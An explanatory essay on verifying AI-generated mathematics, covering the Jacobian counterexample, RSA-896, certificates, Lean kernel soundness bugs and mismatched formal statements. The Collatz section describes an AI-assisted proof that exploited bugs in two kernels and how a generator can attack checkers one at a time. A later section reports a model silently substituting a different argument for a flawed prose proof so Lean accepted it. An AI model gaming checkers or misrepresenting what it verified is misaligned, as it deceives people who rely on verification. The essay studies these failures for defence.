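Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample in a post on X on 19 July 2026. The formula was short enough to fit in a post, and Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified it by the next morning in London. Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. In the first days neither the prompts nor the model's output were public, so outsiders could not tell how far Alpöge had guided the search or how many attempts had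 failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that such announcements are "a numerator without a denominator". The missing count of attempts is a good reason not to infer a success rate from these announcements, but it does not affect whether the conjecture is false.

### The check by hand

The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

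*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Alpöge also gave three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first, every term vanishes except the *z* in *F*₁. For the second, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and

*F*₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*F*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

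*F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The calculation for the third point is the same with some signs reversed. No map can undo *F*, because such a map would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

It remains to show that the determinant is constant, which takes a page of algebra or less with a shortcut. Multiply *x* by some non-zero number *t*, and divide *y* by *t* and *z* by *t*². This divides *F*₁ by *t*² and *F*₂ by *t*, and multiplies *F*₃ by *t*. The factors cancel in the determinant, so its value stays the same, and choosing *t* = 1/*x* moves any point with *x* ≠ 0 to one with *x* = 1. There, write *u* for 1 + *y*. The derivatives of *F*₃ are 8 − 6*u* − 3*z*, −3 and −1. Adding multiples of the third column of derivatives to the other two turns the first two of these into zeros without altering the determinant, which then comes out as *uQ* − 2*P*, where

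*P* = 3*u*²*z* + 9*u*³ − 15*u*² + 3*u* + 1

*Q* = 6*uz* + 18*u*² − 30*u* + 6.

Everything cancels except −2. When *x* = 0, the derivatives of *F*₃ are 2, 0 and 0, and the determinant is −2 straight away.

Readers who distrust their algebra can use a computer. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of Mathematica code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the argument in Isabelle, a program that tests every step of a formal proof. They confirmed that the nine expressions are the derivatives, that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that no polynomial inverse exists. The formal check guards against a bug in an algebra program or a mistake in the definitions, though the definitions here are short and have been in textbooks for decades. They also extended the result to every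 higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, shows that the model's own statements were unreliable on this question. The blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample, even though a model from the same family had found one.

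The check does not explain why the map exists. The determinant of a map of this degree can have degree 18, and Tao counts 1,329 non-constant coefficients that must all vanish, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. A search restricted to maps with the scaling symmetry used above would face only 36 such conditions, which makes the discovery look less surprising. Explanations soon followed. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes a geometric one, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve, and generalises it to build new counterexamples in three, four and five dimensions. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the polynomial *x* + *x*²*y*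 + *x*³*z* and reaches essentially Alpöge's map. Mathematicians badly wanted these explanations, but none of them made the refutation more certain.

### A factorisation that took 30 GPU-years

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a list of public challenges. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor numbers of this kind, though the ones in common use are much longer. Weis (2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics chip running for 30 years.

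Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and that software found the factors of RSA-896. A mistake by Claude could have been anywhere in a large body of code, which would have been slow to review. Nobody has to review it, because anyone can multiply the two factors and compare the result with RSA-896. Long multiplication takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. This check does not show that the method would work on larger numbers. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, a common standard.

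### Certificates and the class NP

Alpöge's three points are a *certificate*, which is extra data that comes with an answer and makes the answer quick to confirm. Readers can confirm that the points share an image by substituting them into the formula. Without the points, they would have to solve a system of equations to find out whether any two points share an image.

Computer scientists use this idea to define NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and 1,000,000?" is such a question, and the factor is the certificate. The definition doesn't require "no" answers to have certificates, or anyone to be able to find the certificates for "yes" answers. P is the class of yes-or-no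 questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most experts believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding is sometimes much harder than checking, but nobody has proved it.

Each problem in NP is a family of questions of every size, so a single conjecture does not belong to NP, but the practical lesson still applies. An unreliable generator is most useful where a right answer comes with a certificate, and it makes sense to ask for both.

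### Programs that check programs

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed applying this to ordinary software. Proving that a program is right on every input is difficult, and testing it on some inputs doesn't show that it is right on the others. Their program checkers check only the output the user cares about. A checker may also run the program on other inputs. It must accept if the program is right on all inputs, and it must almost certainly report an error if the output being checked is wrong.

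One of their examples concerns a program that decides whether two network diagrams show the same network with different labels. Suppose the program answers that they differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first diagram. If the two diagrams differ, a correct program always gets this right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which diagram was chosen, so the program's answer will be wrong half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a false answer goes undetected is about one in a million.

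A *certifying algorithm* supplies a certificate with every output, which saves the checker this interrogation. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed such algorithms in 2011. For example, a program might try to seat wedding guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit at the same one. If it succeeds, the seating plan is the certificate. If it reports that no plan exists, it outputs a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the last and the first, who have also quarrelled, would end up at the same table.

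### Freivalds's test

Some outputs have no certificate but can still be checked quickly using random numbers. People used to check long multiplications by casting out nines, which means replacing each number with its remainder after division by 9. Weis's factors leave remainders of 8 and 2. The product of these remainders is 16, which leaves 7, as does RSA-896. This check takes a few minutes by hand, but it accepts about one wrong answer in nine and always misses two swapped digits, and repeating it doesn't catch any more errors.

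In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test for matrix products without such a blind spot. Suppose a program claims that *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*. Toss a coin for each column to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. Multiply *B* by *r*, multiply *A* by the result, and compare with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two lists always agree. As a small example, let

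*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *AB* = [19 22; 43 50],

and suppose the program gives 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *B* times *r* is (6, 8) and *A* times that is (22, 50), but *C* times *r* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0) both sides give (19, 43), and the error gets through.

A wrong *C* passes each round at most half the time. The coin for an error's column can be treated as the last one tossed. Its two possible results change the difference between the two sides in the error's row by different amounts, so at most one of them can make that difference zero. The rounds are independent, so a wrong product passes 20 of them with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

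Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each time takes *n*² ordinary multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, whereas computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

This test avoids two problems with using language models as judges. Each round uses fresh coin tosses, so the rounds share no blind spots, and repeating the test lowers the false-accept rate as much as the arithmetic predicts. That rate also has an upper limit for every wrong matrix, whichever generator produced it, provided that the coins are tossed after the matrix is fixed, because a generator that knew the tosses in advance could tailor an error to them. Even if only one proposed product in 10,000 were right, one that passed 20 rounds would be right about 99% of the time, and ten more rounds would reduce the remaining chance of error about a thousandfold.

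The same trick works on Alpöge's determinant. If it were not always −2, adding 2 to it would give a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 18. If we choose *x*, *y* and *z* at random from the whole numbers up to a million, the probability that such a polynomial is zero is at most 18 in a million. Finding that the determinant is exactly −2 at one random point is therefore strong evidence that it is −2 everywhere.

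### "Here is one" and "there is none"

The map, the factors and FunSearch's cap set all support claims that something exists, which are usually easier to confirm than claims that something doesn't. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions. According to Monash Lens, computations have confirmed it there for polynomials up to degree 100. A single counterexample of degree 101 or more would disprove it, but if there are no counterexamples, searching alone can't prove that.

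The definition of NP has the same asymmetry. If a salesman can visit 50 towns within 5,000 kilometres, the route proves it. If he can't, nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is always short, and most experts expect that none exists. Claims that something is the best possible have the same problem, because proving that a route is the shortest requires showing that no shorter one exists. Similarly, the equations confirm that AlphaEvolve's method works with 48 multiplications, but they don't show whether 47 would be enough.

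Some claims that something doesn't exist can also be checked from a short proof, and these exceptions are valuable. For example, 7 divides both 91 and 35, and the equation 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both must also divide 7. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short certificate, although being prime means having no smaller factors apart from 1. The odd ring of wedding guests is another exception. Each one depends on a theorem, which somebody had to prove once, that a particular kind of evidence exists whenever the thing in question is absent.

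Benchmark designers have run into the limits of checkable objects. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers a program can check. Some ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and the program accepts a formula that matches up to 20 digits. Wang and colleagues rightly treat such a match as a strong conjecture, not a proof. The number *e* raised to the power π√163, for example, is within a trillionth of an 18-digit whole number but does not equal it. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and have no checkable object. Even when a problem does ask for an object, it may not exist. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, another collection, estimates that this is so for 10–40% of its problems.

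Most claims that something does not exist, then, can be certified only by a proof. A computer can check a fully formal proof in time that grows with its length, and the proof can be recoded so that sampling a few places exposes almost any error, but nobody can say in advance how long the proof will be. A single zero off the critical line would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the first proof of it ran to 17 million lines.

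## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two proof checkers accepted

Programs that check formal proofs can contain bugs. In July 2026, two such programs accepted an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture is false.

### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. Here is a complete Lean proof that 3 is odd.

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

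theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines "odd": a number *n* is odd if there is some *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1. On the second line, `odd 3` is the *formal statement*, and everything after `:=` is the *proof term*, an expression that contains all the evidence. Here the proof term is a pair. The number 1 is the proposed value of *k*, and `rfl` stands for the claim that the two sides of 3 = 2 × 1 + 1 have the same value. The checker calculates both sides and accepts the proof. In slides for a talk, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tries to prove the same statement with 2 in place of 1, and Lean rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

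Longer proofs work the same way because Lean treats statements as *types*. In programming, the type of an expression is the kind of thing it stands for, such as a number or a piece of text, and asking for the square root of a piece of text is a type error. In Lean, the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "if *n* is odd, then *n* + 2 is odd" is a function that takes a proof that *n* is odd, which is a pair containing some *k*, and returns a proof that *n* + 2 is odd, which is a pair containing *k* + 1. Applying it to the proof above gives a proof that 5 is odd, but applying it to a proof that 4 is even would be a type error. To check a proof of any length, the checker goes through a single expression and confirms that each part has the type its place requires.

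The *kernel* is the part of Lean that does this. People and language models usually write short commands that search for a proof term instead of writing the term themselves. A component called the elaborator turns what they write into full expressions. As long as the kernel is correct, mistakes in these steps can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of where it came from.

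Lean also has *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. A command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can see whether the author has added another or used the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof.

The statement `False` should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if a kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it can be made to accept a proof of any other statement, including any open conjecture. A bug that allows this is a *soundness bug*. Such bugs used to be rare in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes Mario Carneiro's project to verify a Lean kernel, records that nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. But people writing proofs in Lean 3 were trying to prove theorems, not to find bugs in the kernel, so a low false-accept rate on their honest mistakes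 is a poor guide to what happens when a search targets those bugs.

### How the false proof got through

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying one rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. An exception could be a loop that avoids 1, which anyone could confirm by arithmetic, or a sequence that grows for ever, which would need a proof.

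On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

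*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the bug in Lean's kernel involved nested types. Lean lets users define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, might consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. This type is nested because the smaller trees sit inside another type, the list. The kernel first rewrites such a definition in a simpler form. If the containing type had a parameter that its contents never used, the rewriting removed that parameter before the kernel had checked it. A user could therefore put an expression with a type error there without the kernel detecting it.

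Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions pick one component out of a larger object, such as the first number of a pair, and include the name of the object's type. The old version of nanoda didn't verify this name. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression with the wrong type name in the parameter that Lean's kernel didn't check.

Lean's elaborator would have caught the type error, but Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura called proposals to ban such code misguided. An attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so safety can't depend on an untrusted component to block bad terms. Lean also offers a tool called comparator for proofs that might be dishonest. It copies the proof into a plain data file, so that the author's code can't interfere, and rechecks it against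 a trusted copy of the statement. According to Lean's release note for the fix (2026), the bug worked even there, because the faulty definition was part of the data.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two users of formal methods, describes Kumar's stunt as part of the launch of his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that he helped to write and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. He was not trying to deceive mathematicians for long, and everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. No one has shown that an AI cheated on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, wrote in December that he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026)).

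The post's two authors have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds the flaw. One expects this to happen. The other thinks that such tricks are brittle. For instance, writing Kumar's definition as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. But he too worries that a small exploit, which is easy to find in a small file, would be hard to find in the millions of lines that a language model can produce.

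### When a second checker helps

Suppose that each of two checkers passes one wrong proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, only one wrong proof in a million passes both. If the errors are correlated, the share that passes both is

*a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the false-accept rate of each checker, here 0.001, and *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong proofs. The last column of the table gives the chance that a proof accepted by both is right, for a generator whose proofs are right once in 10,000 times and checkers that never reject a right one.

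| Correlation (*ρ*) | Wrong proofs that pass both | Chance that an accepted proof is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a joint failure eleven times as likely as it would be with independent errors. Shared code is one source of correlation. Carneiro's kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for handling these types was translated from the official code. Adding more kernels therefore doesn't necessarily add protection, and the same worry applies if similar language models write many of them. Lean's Kernel Arena, a website that tests kernels against one another, includes one that Claude Code wrote by itself.

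The bugs in Lean and nanoda, however, were unrelated. On wrong proofs picked at random, the two checkers' errors might well have been independent. Both checkers still accepted Kumar's proof because it had not been picked at random.

A search can find joint failures even when they are rare. If one wrong proof in a million gets past both checkers, a generator that submits a million wrong proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. It needs far fewer attempts if it can attack the checkers one at a time. Suppose it takes about 1,000 attempts to find a bug in the first checker, and an exploit of that bug can contain any expression. The generator then needs about 1,000 more attempts to find an expression that the second checker wrongly accepts, for a total of about 2,000 instead of a million. Kumar's proof had this structure, and its maker may have needed far fewer attempts, since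 the bug in nanoda was already public.

Multiplying the rates is a habit from safety engineering. As the blog microkerneldude points out, that field assumes that faults are random, rare and independent. This is reasonable for physical parts, since nobody is searching for a load that will break two bolts at once. For proof checkers, multiplying works only if the errors are independent on the candidates people actually submit. Lean's reference manual cautiously classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, whatever their authors intended.

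A second checker is still useful, because an attacker needs two bugs instead of one, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. If he is right, separate checkers can all become vulnerable at about the same time, even if they share no code.

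### Paulson's spare car

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that storing proof terms for a second program to check wastes memory. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, then finding when it does that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

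Isabelle follows a design without stored proofs that Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. The program has a type of object called a theorem, and only the kernel's functions can create one. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the program can combine these functions in any way, but it can't create a theorem without them. Isabelle can discard the steps once the theorem exists.

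Paulson also complains that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel. Isabelle's kernel contains only a little logic, and its developers constructed recursive data types from that, with proofs at every stage. Paulson describes this as hard work, but a mistake in it can't make the system accept a contradiction, because the code is outside the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such types, and Kumar's bug was in one of them. Paulson uses Bertrand Russell's terms, calling it "theft" to build the rules in and "honest toil" to derive them. He also blames proof terms for the bug, because only the systems that have them seem to need such large kernels. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

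In his postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, de Moura defends separate rechecking. He sees a main advantage of proof terms in letting a kernel check them in a separate process from the code that produced them. In Milner's design, the kernel shares a program with the code that searches for proofs, so its protection depends on the programming language keeping the two apart. Relying on the language is reasonable when colleagues wrote the code, but less so with thousands of files from a language model, any of which might contain code that tampers with memory.

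Nanoda rejected the exploits for every one of the bugs found next, which also counts against Paulson's claim that a second checker catches nothing. This shows that a second checker would have helped, but because people had gone looking for those bugs, it doesn't show that one had already kept anyone from accepting a false theorem. Paulson has the better argument about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers have since moved toward his view. Breitner wrote a tool that constructs all of Lean's data types, including nested ones, from five basic types and proves that they obey the usual rules. Arthur Adjedj, another contributor, is working on simpler kernels.

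### The bug hunt

On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Lean's release note (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not vulnerable to it. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, which led to six fixes.

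According to Lean's notes for the August release (2026), three of the six changes fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed lesser faults. Only one of the bugs could get past comparator when it used the official kernel alone. The August release made twelve changes to the kernel in total, including fixes for the July bugs and some general strengthening. Five of the twelve were for definite soundness bugs.

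This record is troubling for a program that people are meant to trust, but the bug hunt also shows AI lowering a checker's false-accept rate. A proof of `False` is a good target for an unreliable generator because anyone can confirm that the kernel accepts it. However, a hunt can't show that no bugs remain, which would require proving the kernel correct.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner's first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, resembled the certifying algorithms described earlier. He wanted a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, so that every accepted proof came with evidence that nanoda had checked that proof correctly. This version checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but he abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

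The alternative was to prove once that a kernel never accepts a bad proof. In October 2026 Lean began shipping with such a kernel, con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type corresponds to a member of it. The type `False` corresponds to the empty set. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. A proof of `False` would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept one.

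This rules out all programming mistakes in the kernel, including bugs like Kumar's. It also doesn't slow down checking. On Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean's users turned to con-leche to check it.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler, which translates it into code a computer can run, and on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and handles large numbers. A bug in either could make a correct algorithm produce a wrong verdict, and both have had bugs. kirancodes' *Who watches the watchers* describes one from April 2026, in which a program that used Lean's file-reading function could write past the end of its allotted memory. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof”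 of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, exploited another. For a tiny slice at an extremely distant position in a text, the result was an empty text under Lean's logic, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Ilunga used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof used an option that accepts the compiled code's answer as an axiom, and this axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms, so the kernel was not at fault.

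To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and a tool called Aeneas helped to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well. By the reasoning above, there could still be two different bugs that a search could combine. But an attacker would have far fewer options than before, because they could no longer use a mistake in the checking algorithm and would have to find a proof that makes both compiled programs go wrong. A new command runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron on the same proof, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

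Even if all of this works, some things must still be taken on trust. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so in principle a bug there could have let a faulty proof through. This is a smaller risk than relying on the official kernel for every new theorem, because other kernels can recheck this one fixed proof. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind it is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so any such proof has to assume something from outside. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that translating a type theory like Lean's into set theory requires the standard axioms and a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist.

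Size is a more practical limit. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far, which gives some support to Paulson's complaint about the weight of stored proofs. No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) calls this the first thing to ask about any Lean proof.

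## Correct proofs of the wrong statement: OpenAI's 722 papers and the Erdős problems

A formal statement can look right and still differ from the one someone meant to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example on his blog, Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as follows.

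```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then the two sides differ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little harm, because a false statement can't be proved. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone excludes zero but accidentally adds the condition that *z* is no larger than *x*. Then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ is larger than *x*ⁿ, which is at least *z*ⁿ, so the proof takes one line. Lean would accept the proof, and the file could still be named after Fermat's theorem.

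Definitions can hide the same kind of mistake. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give the example of defining *n* as the least natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers must return a value even when the set is empty, and it returns 0. A definition that uses this function therefore sets *n* to 0, and Lean will prove facts about *n* as if it existed.

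### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. The next day it withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs, and regard this as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

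None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Proof checkers are very good at catching sign errors, so formalising the papers would probably have exposed this one. OpenAI had warned in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code does not always check the main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the release, and for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete and included whatever it had.

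One example is OpenAI's paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns local rings, which algebraists use to describe a shape near a single point. A ring's multiplicity measures how far the shape is from being smooth there. It is 1 at an ordinary point of a curve and 2 where the curve crosses itself. According to the conjecture, the multiplicity never goes down when a local ring is enlarged to another in a well-behaved way, called a flat extension. The paper claims a proof with no restriction on the ring's dimension, residue field or characteristic, which a partial result would typically restrict.

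The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement, but it isn't the conjecture. If the file compiles, readers can believe the corollary because Lean has checked it. The rest of the argument for the full conjecture is an *unchecked remainder*, a part of the answer that no check has covered, and it needs a referee as much as any other mathematical argument. A reader can find this gap by comparing the theorem in the paper with the theorem in the code, which requires knowing both Lean and some commutative algebra but not following either proof. A label such as "formalised in Lean" doesn't show it. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes the code attached to the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, has the same gap.

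Other formal statements in the release are much easier to assess. One of its best-known papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake or a trick. But when they wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still had not done the necessary checks for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

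### Statements that take thousands of lines

A statement can be hard to read even when its last few lines are short. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Around 5,600 of those lines affect what the statement means, because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

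He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does guard against one kind of mistake. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and nobody could prove it. But the proof wouldn't expose a definition that was too loose. If one of the families took in groups it shouldn't, the list would still contain every finite simple group, and the theorem would be true but would tell us less. A family that included every group would make the theorem trivial.

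An unproved conjecture lacks even this evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Until someone proves or refutes that statement, the only way to check whether it matches the conjecture is to examine those lines.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and published a paper and a Lean version. The following day, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) described a new use of Lean in this race, which is to time-stamp a claim to a theorem before writing it up in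 a way that people can follow.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. They write that a model usually produces such a formalisation by starting from the formal statement, with a prose proof as a guide, and revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. No step compares the finished code with the prose, and if the prose contains an error, the model has to find a different argument to finish.

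They demonstrate this with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original is 1 and the factorised version is −1. The model was supposed to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof is valid, but that doesn't make the original argument valid.

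The Navier–Stokes paper supplies two more technical examples. The first concerns functions on a plane that repeat in both directions, and an operation *N* that combines the rates of change of such a function. The paper needs to undo *N*, and to bound the size of the result. Write ‖*G*‖ₘ for the largest value reached by *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *m*. The two versions are

paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

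Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that don't depend on *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper uses four extra derivatives of *F*, whereas the closest Lean theorem uses five. The Lean version is weaker, so it does not certify the paper's estimate.

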